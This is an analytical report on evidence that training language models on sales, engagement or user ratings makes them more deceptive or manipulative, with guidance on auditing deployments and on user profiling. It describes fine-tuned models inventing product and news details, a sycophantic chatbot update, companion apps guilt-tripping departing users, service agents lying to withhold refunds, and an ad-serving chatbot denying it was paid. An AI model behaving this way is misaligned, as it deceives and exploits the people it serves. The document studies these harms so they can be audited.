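In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training closer to ordinary marketing, using two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for a product listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated shoppers each chose the pitch they would buy from. GPT-4o-mini played the shoppers from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Two further experiments used the same design for campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and for social media posts based on news articles.

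El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most shoppers chose and trains the model to write more like it. Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each shopper thought of the two pitches. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. After training on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, each model wrote messages about 1,024 new ones, and GPT-4o checked these messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage that GPT-4o flagged.

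| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
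| Encouragement of harm on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Training raised 18 of the 20 rates. The two exceptions were both rates of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 percent in one case and 5.53 percent in the other. "Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. For example, a trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the listing didn't mention the material.

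The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 percent, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The abstract also combines figures from different models or methods. It pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, and the 14 percent comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, although Qwen gained only 2.4 points with the method that produced those increases. The social media figures come from the same model and method. El and Zou's mismatched pairs also appear unchanged in the abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026.

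The 6.3 percent means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3 percent of contests against the untrained model's, instead of 50 percent. It is not an increase in sales in the usual sense.

Chance could explain several of the increases. In a standard test that counts each message as an independent observation, Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce, but its increase in sales misrepresentation is not. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models receive no information about the audience, so their rates should have been about the same both times. But Llama's rate of social media disinformation before training was 7.78 percent the first time and 5.86 percent the second. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest decrease that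 seemed to come from training.

With the second audience, 13 of the 20 rates rose. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language increased for both models and both methods, as they had with the original audience, while encouragement of harm mostly fell. The sales result is therefore small but consistent in direction. Its cause is less clear. With the original audience, Qwen won only 50.08 percent of its sales contests after rejection fine-tuning, so the extra misrepresentation gave it almost no advantage. The false details may have come along with a more enthusiastic style.

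El and Zou also tested the trained model's writing on real people, showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. The comparisons reused the same people and the same 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent answers. It still suggests that persuasion learned from simulated shoppers can work on real people. The test doesn't show whether the false details helped, because the participants weren't checking the descriptions against the products and didn't buy anything.

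El and Zou didn't test transfer, because they tested each model only on the kind of writing it was trained for. A model trained on sales pitches, for example, never wrote a campaign speech. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job but accepted the sales and social media jobs. That rule keeps manipulation out of elections only if nothing a model learns from selling products carries over to campaigning.

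### What happened in real products

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

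This is the closest real case to the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Both the users and their ratings were real. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Flattery is also milder than lying about a booking, although it can weaken someone's judgement when they are asking whether a plan is bad.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on user approval, the same signal that had made the model flattering. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

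In 2025 Julian De Freitas and two colleagues published *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a study of how companion chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They collected 1,200 farewells from six popular apps, with a language model playing the user. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in about 37 percent of cases on average. Some characters tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret they were about to share, and some wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used emotional pressure.

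De Freitas and his colleagues then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. After users said goodbye, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement as neutral ones. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying the conversation, but a reward that counts messages would still favour guilt-tripping them.

It's less clear that such a reward made the apps behave this way. Most don't publish what they train on, and a character might cling to the user because of its written instructions or because the model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction. Chai, whose training for longer conversations is public, used emotional pressure in 13.5 percent of farewells, the lowest rate among the five. But Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the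 few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of who uses these apps.

### Simulated users are easier to pressure

Most of the experimental evidence relies on simulated people, who respond too well to sales pressure. Chen (2026) tested this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Chen stopped each conversation at several points, asked a language model to write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real customer's message. Another model labelled both messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

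The simulated customers closely matched the real people who went on to pay, but were much worse at imitating those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25 percent of the messages and simulated ones in 13.5 percent. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The gap was widest after the agent had made a sales pitch, when 75 percent of simulated customers were weighing up the purchase, compared with 45 percent of real ones. There was almost no difference after a neutral question.

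Telling the simulated customers that they could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because it made them more resistant in every case, including when they were playing people who had in fact bought. Pruksachatkun and Wan (2026), in *CustomerSim*, found a similar weakness in simulated shoppers, who tended to let the sales agent's tone sway them and to drift from their assigned preferences.

El and Zou's simulated shoppers had even less freedom, because they had to buy one of the two products. A pushy pitch could beat a calm one but could never drive the customer away. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the effects in their experiments. The human test has the same problem, because participants also had to pick one of two descriptions.

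The objection is weaker against Williams and colleagues, because their 2 percent result requires only a few people who respond badly. Developers also use simulated customers to train commercial agents, not just to study them, and there the lack of realism adds to the risk. An agent that practises on customers who never leave will learn to push harder than real customers would reward.

### Refunds and reputation punish only some lies

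A retailer that lies to its customers faces returns, bad reviews and lost customers. If the training reward accounts for these consequences, it may not favour lying. The field evidence from shops is fairly reassuring. Tannenbaum measured revenue after refunds and cancellations, and it was still higher with Javo than with no agent. He also cites a trial on a large international shopping platform, in which a chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent without worsening returns or ratings.

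The trial counted refunds, but Javo's training did not. Besides its training in limits, Javo had a filter that checked prices and policies before the customer saw them. The trial shows that a sales agent with these protections can make money without a surge in returns. It doesn't show what the reward alone would have produced.

Customers can punish a lie only if they discover it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Language models worked as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, rental deposits and health insurance. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to. They then gave it a private business goal, such as keeping the refund in the company, without telling it to lie.

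Across 18 models, about a quarter of the conversations contained a lie. Without the business goal, the rate was at most about 2 percent in the models for which the researchers report it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. A sentence or two in the instructions was enough to produce the lies, without any commercial training. For someone choosing a customer-service agent, the starting model and the prompt may matter more than whether the supplier has fine-tuned it.

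The same researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to get the results the company wanted. Its rate of lying barely changed: it was 51 percent before training and 50 to 53 percent after. Training it to give customers what they were owed lowered the rate to 40 percent. This is the best evidence against the idea that any commercial reward leads to deception, but it's limited. The training was small in scale, and only 10 percent of the original conversations ended the way the company wanted, which left few successes to learn from. It would also have been hard to rule out an increase of eight or ten points.

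The simulated customers in this experiment could look up the policy and caught about two thirds of the model's lies, whereas El and Zou's shoppers saw only the pitches. That may help explain why lying spread in El and Zou's experiment but not in this one, though the two differ in many other ways. When the researchers in this experiment made customers more trusting, the models lied about as often as before, but many more of the lies succeeded.

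Reputation can quickly discourage manipulation when everyone sees the same behaviour. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update. De Freitas and his colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to leave the app and to criticise it to others. But if an app is trained on the length of each day's conversation, the extra messages a manipulative farewell produces are rewarded immediately, and a cancellation two months later may never affect the training. If the manipulation reaches only 2 percent of users, the other 98 percent can still honestly review the chatbot as excellent.

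### How to audit a deployment

If the operator has a reward model, the most direct check is to test it before any training. An auditor can write pairs of messages that contain the same offer, one honest and one manipulative, and see which scores higher. About 200 pairs are enough to detect a reward model that scores the manipulative message higher 60 percent of the time. Training with such a model will probably make manipulation more common.

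The same check is possible with logs when there is no reward model, but it takes far more data. In the furniture example, reliably detecting that misleading messages sell slightly better than honest ones takes roughly 78,000 messages. A shop that sends 1,000 a week would need a year and a half. A supplier that pools data from a thousand such shops would have enough within a day. In ordinary logs, though, the effect of a January sale can still be mistaken for the effect of a message.

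After training, the auditor should give the old and new models the same situations and count the manipulative messages from each. Small increases in rare behaviour take a lot of messages to find. If the rate is $p_1$ before training and $p_2$ after it, the number of messages needed from each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase. For Qwen's rise in sales misrepresentation, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, the required sample is about 6,700 messages from each model. El and Zou used 1,024, which gave them only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an increase of that size. A small pilot that finds "no significant increase" is therefore weak evidence of safety.

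| What the audit has to detect | Messages needed from each model |
|---|---|
| A rise from 0.91% to 1.43% | 6,700 |
| The same rise, if the checker wrongly flags 1% of honest messages and misses 20% of misleading ones | 17,500 |
| A rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, as in Qwen's social media posts | 500 |
| A rise from 0.91% to 26.9% among vulnerable users, testing only them | 30 |

No one will read 13,400 sales messages carefully, so most audits will use a language model as the checker. In El and Zou's validation, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 examples, but the set contained only ten negative examples for each kind of harm. That is too few to reveal a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and when the behaviour is rare, such a rate could mean that more than half of the flagged sales pitches are honest. People should therefore check a sample of the messages that the checker passed as well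 as those it flagged. They also need the stock records, prices and tool errors from the time of each conversation, or they will make the same mistake as the filter that approved the advice about subtitles.

An audit that only counts lies can also miss a change in how often they succeed. In the customer-service study, Llama didn't clearly lie more often under the business goal after training on conversations that a judge had graded for deception. But in a separate test without that goal, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41 percent to about 77 percent. The increase was similar whether the training had rewarded lying or honesty, and it rests on a small number of lies, so the cause is uncertain. An audit would at least detect such a change if it recorded whether the customer believed a false claim and lost something by it.

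The biggest weakness of all these methods is that they rely on averages. A rise from 0.91 to 1.43 percent could mean that the risk is slightly higher for every customer, or that the rate rose from 0.91 to 26.9 percent for 2 percent of customers and stayed the same for the rest. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with customers in that 2 percent. Testing that group separately takes about 30 conversations with each model, compared with the 6,700 needed to detect the same change in the average.

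The auditor can do this with matched pairs of test users, like the two men who shouted at their kitchen staff. Both send the same messages, but one has a profile suggesting loneliness, debt or unusual trust in the chatbot. If the replies differ in ways that go beyond sensible extra care, the model is exploiting the vulnerability. Choosing the profiles is difficult. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the sign of a vulnerable user was a fondness for the colour red, which no auditor would have thought to test without first looking at the information the system had about its users.

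## Check how much the system learns about individual people

A chatbot can single out vulnerable customers only if something in its data sets them apart, though this can be as minor as a favourite colour. An assessor therefore needs to know what information the system holds about each person, how accurate that information is, and whether it changes what the system writes. The information can also reach high-stakes settings more directly than through the model's weights, because a company can sell or share a customer list without retraining anything.

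### What a user model contains

A user model is whatever a system has learned or guessed about a person and uses to predict how that person will respond. Suppose a shopper tells the furniture retailer's assistant, "I've just moved out on my own and I keep putting off buying a sofa." She has stated two facts, from which a language model might infer that she is in her twenties, recently separated or short of money, and all three guesses could be wrong. The retailer's logs may also record her past responses, for example that she ignored two discount emails and opened one about free returns.

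The language model also represents the shopper internally, in patterns of activity that correspond to features such as age or income. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the activity inside an open Llama 2 chatbot. When they altered that activity, the chatbot's answers changed to suit a different kind of user. This part of the user model isn't stored in a file, so the shopper could not find it by asking for her data. It lasts only as long as the conversation, but anyone with the transcript can recreate it by running the model again.

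A single prompt can turn a transcript into a written profile. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model list as many personal attributes as it can and score its confidence in each, from 0.9 or more for something the user clearly stated down to 0.1 for a speculative guess. If a retailer stores the attributes without the scores, it can no longer distinguish a guess, such as "recently separated", from a fact, such as the customer's delivery address.

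### How a conversation becomes a choice of appeal

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that profiles its users and slips advertisements into its answers. They printed one participant's conversation alongside the growing profile. The participant first wrote about wanting a better-paid job and being torn between two subjects, and the profile described someone in their mid to late twenties, ambitious, indecisive and interested in financial stability. After a message about studying IT and perhaps switching to accounting, the profile described a male IT student, although neither message had mentioned gender. When the participant asked for a job with as little human contact as possible, the profile added "introverted".

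The system also assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. It then gave the language model the profile and the product, with instructions to appeal to the user and mention the product "subtly and smoothly". This system never learned which appeals worked. A commercial system can learn this by comparing similar people who received different messages and estimating how often each message led to a sale. It can also learn when to make the appeal, since a chatbot has more information about the user's preferences later in the conversation, as Fuqua School of Business' *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations* points out.

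Let $p(a,x)$ be the chance that message $a$ sells to a person with profile $x$. The most that tailoring can add is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a p(a,x)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(a,x)\big]$$

The first term is the sales rate when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the rate when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. If the same message works best for everyone, tailoring adds nothing, however detailed the profiles are.

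Suppose that half the furniture retailer's customers are cautious and half are impatient, and that its two messages sell at these rates:

| | Reminder about free returns | Warning about low stock |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious shoppers | 6% | 3% |
| Impatient shoppers | 3% | 5% |

Sending everyone the returns reminder sells to 4.5 percent of shoppers, while perfect tailoring sells to 5.5 percent. If the system classifies each shopper correctly with probability $q$, tailoring sells to $3+2.5q$ percent, which beats sending everyone the reminder only when $q$ is above 0.6.

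### How accurately chats reveal personality

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews a system trained on more than 3 million job interview transcripts. The system's personality estimates had an average correlation of 0.37 with the measured traits. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the system would place people on the correct side of average about 62 percent of the time. In the furniture example, tailoring with guesses this accurate would raise sales from 4.5 to 4.55 percent.

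A system may learn even less from a short conversation. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) tested models on short pieces of natural dialogue. The most accurate model rated agency (roughly, how assertive a person is) exactly right 30 percent of the time and within one step 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model in general, was exactly right less than 6 percent of the time. By contrast, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* describes a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built simulated versions of them, which reproduced their answers with 85 percent accuracy. A user may tell a companion app that much in a week, but a customer will almost never tell a furniture shop as much.

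It is only partly reassuring if a system guesses personality poorly, because it can influence people without those guesses. If a shopper has twice bought something within an hour of a low-stock warning, the retailer can send her a third warning without knowing anything about her personality.

### Experiments on tailored messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that language models could write for a personality type. The researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT for short messages aimed at one trait, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and measured participants' traits with questionnaires. Across seven studies with 1,788 people in total, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant preference for messages that matched the participant's traits.

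Their most realistic study involved 297 people whose personalities they already knew. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad aimed at their most pronounced trait. People whose first ad for a weekend in Rome was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad. The tailored ads had no clear advantage for Nike sneakers, and nobody spent any money in either case.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested conversations instead of single messages. They had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4 percent of the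 time when the two were not equally persuasive.

That figure combines the effect of the six facts with the effect of facing GPT-4. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds of agreement by 48.7 percent, with a plausible range from a 2.9 percent fall to a 127.6 percent rise. On the same scale as the 64.4 percent figure, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60 percent of the time, with a range of 49 to 69 percent. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit from tailoring to a large one. GPT-4 relied mostly on logic and factual knowledge, and its style changed little when it had the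 facts. Any benefit therefore probably came from choosing different arguments rather than from more emotional pressure.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran real ads for a travel article on Meta's platforms (*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*). They showed British women, men, young adults and older adults a generic ad, three versions tailored to their group, and a picture with no text. Tailoring did not reliably increase likes, comments and other reactions. Among older adults, 14 percent reacted to the ad written in a tone meant for them, and 19 percent to the generic ad. Women reacted more to the tailored ads (25 to 27 percent) than to the generic one (21 percent), but about as many (26 percent) reacted to the picture with no text.

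Meta's software chose which people within each group saw each ad, so this was not a true randomized experiment. The researchers also found that wording can change the audience. When they set no target group, men made up 63 percent of the audience for the picture alone and 54 percent when the text addressed women. This means an advertiser can use Meta's knowledge of its users without seeing it.

### Why the results conflict

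Several of these experiments asked different questions.

| Study | What the message was fitted to | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, most tests | Personality or moral values, from a questionnaire | Messages for other types of people | Usually preferred |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | A generic ad | Better for a trip, unclear for shoes |
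| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts, including politics | The same model without the facts | Uncertain |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age group or gender | A generic ad | No reliable gain |

The choice of comparison can by itself make tailoring look strong or weak. In the furniture example, 5.5 percent of shoppers buy after seeing a perfectly matched message and 3 percent after a perfectly mismatched one, an apparent gain of 83 percent. The gain over the best generic message is 22 percent, and a retailer already using a good generic message can hope only for this smaller gain. *LLM-Generated Ads* compared AI-written ads with human-written ones. People chose the AI-written ads 51.1 percent of the time, but both kinds were tailored to personality, so the result doesn't show whether tailoring helped.

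The benefit of tailoring a message also depends on how much the system knows about each person. A message written for women, or for people over 55, is unlikely to suit most of them better than a generic one, because people within these groups differ so much. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report no benefit from fitting political messages to demographic attributes, though they expect that better models or methods might find one. By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience, which the researchers had measured directly. A company that had to guess this trait from chats would see a much smaller effect. If its guesses had a correlation of 0.37 with people's actual openness, only about 37 percent of the relationship between trait and response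 would remain.

People's ratings also tend to overstate how well an ad works. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad, matching still improved the ratings but had no clear effect on how much people would pay. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people, and most groups preferred the generic ad, which had done no better than the others on Meta. When an operator supports a claim about personalization with a survey, the survey shows what people like to read, which may not be what changes their behaviour.

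### Advertising slipped into a chatbot's answers

Tang and colleagues tested their advertising chatbot on 179 people, who used it for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without ads, some used one with hidden ads, and others used one that showed a "Sponsored" link beside answers containing ads. About half of those shown the link did not notice it, and four people clicked on it. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, participants rated answers with hidden ads as more helpful and credible than answers without ads. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references.

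*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) concludes that the ads influenced people's choices about products. The evidence that people failed to notice the ads is stronger than the evidence that the ads influenced them. In the study's statistical tests, the groups did not differ clearly in whether people said the chatbot had changed their mind or affected how they did the tasks. The groups did differ in how people felt about the products mentioned, but that is partly because the chatbot without ads had no products to promote. Every group with ads received ones tailored to user profiles, so the experiment can't show whether the profiles helped.

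Like the customer-service agents that lied for a business goal, this chatbot was an ordinary model following a few lines of instructions. One participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Another asked for help with a job application and got a cover letter that praised the design tool Canva, which the participant thought was inappropriate. An employer would mistake the sponsor's message for the applicant's opinion.

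### Companies that use chats to target advertising

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to target ads, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). OpenAI started more narrowly, with ads based on the current conversation and not on past chats or stored memories, according to Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (August 2026).

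*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reported that by October advertisers could also upload their own customer lists. The lists contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a list must match at least 25,000 users before it can be targeted, and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum protects individuals from a stalker or a very small campaign, but it does little to stop a big retailer from uploading a list of everyone who has ever bought after a low-stock warning. OpenAI would not need to know what the people on the list had in common.

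Some chatbot services also share parts of conversations with companies the user never dealt with. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine services and found that several sent chat titles, prompts or screenshots to outside advertising and tracking companies, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular user. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, six of the nine passed on chat titles or links, and rejecting cookies left about 81 percent of the outside services active. A title such as "Help with missed loan payments" reveals a good deal on its own. These findings don't show what the trackers did with the data.

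### From Facebook likes to election campaigns

Consumer data has moved into politics before. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, which used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Many of the likes were for brands, musicians and films. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. Its personality estimates were much weaker, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.43.

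In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan used a similar method for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Kogan was a psychologist at Cambridge University, where Kosinski and Stillwell had worked on the likes research. His app paid people to take a personality test and collected their Facebook data and their friends' data. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that it might have gathered data on up to 87 million. Kogan and the company used the test results to train a model, scored the friends' personalities from their likes, and matched the scores to American voter records.

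The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people, because an app told users it would not collect their names or other identifying information and then collected their Facebook IDs. It ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known commercial techniques. Her investigators found that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and that some of its staff doubted the predictions. She found no evidence that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party.

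None of this shows that personality targeting changed votes. The best evidence for such targeting came from shopping. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues reported that Facebook ads matched to personality drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ads, in campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that Facebook had chosen who saw each ad. The experiment by El Fraihi and colleagues has the same weakness. Nobody has published a controlled test of Cambridge Analytica's own political ads.

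The case is good evidence that data and methods from consumer settings get used in politics, but it does little to show that they work there. It also suggests that transfer is easiest when the data predicts something directly useful to the new user. Likes for brands and bands predicted party loyalty much better than they predicted personality.

### Who else could use the retailer's customer data?

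Much of what the furniture retailer knows would be useful to a campaign, a lender or a fraudster, though for different reasons.

| What the retailer knows | Value outside the shop |
|---|---|
| Email addresses and phone numbers | High for all three, because they can contact the same people or match them to other records |
| A recent move, a new baby or a separation | High for a campaign or a lender choosing whom to approach, if the fact is true |
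| Instalment plans and missed payments | High for a lender judging risk, and for a fraudster looking for people in debt |
| Orders and delivery dates | High for a fraudster, low for the others |
| Who buys after a warning about low stock | Possibly high for all three, but it may apply only to shopping |
| Guesses about personality | Low unless the guesses are much better than those in the published tests |
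| Preferred sofa size, colour and fabric | Almost none |

The fraudster needs the least psychological skill. A text message asking for a small redelivery fee is far more convincing on the day a sofa is due, and the fraudster only has to read the order list to find that date. A campaign benefits mostly from knowing whom to contact and what they care about. It may already have better political data from brokers, in which case the retailer's file adds little.

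Records of how people respond to pressure are the hardest to judge. Someone who buys a lamp because only two are left may be easy to rush in general, or may just have wanted the lamp. A lender could test this by randomly sending urgent or calm loan offers to people on the retailer's list and checking whether the urgent offer worked better on those who had bought after stock warnings. The retailer can run a safer test in its own shop by giving some randomly chosen customers replies written without their profiles. If sales to those customers don't fall, the profiles add little for the shop, and deleting them would remove a file that someone else might put to worse use.

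## Test whether persuasive skill transfers to other subjects

The furniture retailer's customer list is useful to a pension seller only if the seller wants to reach the same people. A model trained on the retailer's sales might be useful more widely. It may have learned how to answer "I need to think about it", or which fact to mention first, and either could help it sell a pension or a political candidate. Or it may have learned that shoppers like hearing about washable covers, which would help it sell little besides furniture.

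To show that persuasive skill transfers, researchers would have to train a model on commercial results, ask it to persuade people about another subject, and compare it with the same model before the training. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that does all three with real people, though several studies do some of them.

### A model trained on company tweets

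The most direct evidence comes from Adobe. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called PersuasionBench and trained a model to do well on them. To find more and less persuasive versions of the same message, they paired tweets that one business account had posted within 45 days of each other, with nearly the same meaning but very different numbers of likes. They counted the tweet with more likes as the more persuasive. For example, the furniture retailer might have tweeted "New sofas now in store" and, two weeks later, "Come and try our new sofas". After removing news accounts, replies and very frequent posters, the team had 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts, which gave about 1.57 million pairs.

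Nobody showed these tweets to random groups, so something other than the wording could explain the likes. The team checked the most obvious candidate, the time of posting, which explained only about 1 percent of the variation in likes in the final data.

They then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion weights, on four tasks: predicting how many likes a tweet would get, writing a tweet to get a given number of likes, picking the better tweet in a pair, and rewriting the worse one. The training worked on tweets. The model picked the better tweet 77 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 62 percent for GPT-4o. Judging by its ratings in writing contests, it would beat GPT-4o about 58 percent of the time. The judge was another copy of Vicuna, which the team had trained on the whole collection of tweets, so it may have favoured a style the two copies shared.

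Singh and colleagues also tested the model on tasks it had not trained for, and concluded that persuasive ability transfers well between domains.

| What the model had to predict | Vicuna before training | Vicuna after training | A larger GPT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's final opinion on a societal issue (rank correlation) | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Whether a user would like a suggested caption | 45% | 53% | 60% |
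| Whether a company blog post got low, medium or high views | 49.7% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| Whether readers spent a short, medium or long time on the post | 38.9% | 45.9% | 47.2% |
| Which of several accounts a tweet was written for | 25% | 47% | 49% |

The larger model is GPT-4 for the two blog tests and GPT-4o for the rest. The first row looks the most important, because its issues had nothing to do with shopping. Its data came from an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic, which asked people for their opinion before and after they read an AI-written argument. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the model put everyone's final opinion in the right order, and 0 would mean its predictions were useless. Training on tweets improved Vicuna's predictions from almost useless to nearly as good as those of GPT-4o, which had no such training.

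### Why the predictions say little about persuasion

In every row of the table, the model predicts how people will react rather than trying to persuade them. These are different skills, and a good election forecaster can be a poor campaigner. Prediction is still relevant because a company can use a good predictor to choose among drafts, as Chai did with its reward model. But to help with persuasion, the predictor must predict which argument will persuade a person, and the rise from 0.07 to 0.47 doesn't show that the model had learned to do this.

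The reason is that Singh and colleagues gave the model each person's opening opinion along with the argument. Most people's views after reading one short argument are close to their views before it. A program that ignored the argument and repeated the opening opinion might therefore do very well. If opening opinions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and the changes have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\Delta$ and don't depend on where people started, the correlation between opening and final opinions is

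$$r = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that opening opinions vary by 1.5 points on the seven-point scale and the changes vary independently by 1 point. A program that repeated the opening opinion as its prediction would then achieve a correlation of 0.83, far above GPT-4o's 0.51. The published comparison doesn't include such a program, so we can't tell whether any of the models beat it. Vicuna's correlation of 0.07 before fine-tuning suggests that it failed to use even the opening opinion it was given. Fine-tuning may simply have taught it to read the question properly. A better test would compare the predicted change with the actual change.

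The significance figures are also puzzling, because every model should have been tested on the same people. If they are ordinary p-values, a correlation of 0.47 with a p-value of 0.02 implies about 24 people, while a correlation of 0.07 with a p-value of 0.07 implies about 670.

The other tests stay close to marketing, since they use captions, corporate blogs and more company tweets. The blog scores are also less impressive than they look, because answering "medium" every time would be right about half the time if the test posts kept the team's split of 30 percent low, 50 percent medium and 20 percent high. Vicuna did no better than that on views before training (49.7 percent) or on reading time after training (45.9 percent).

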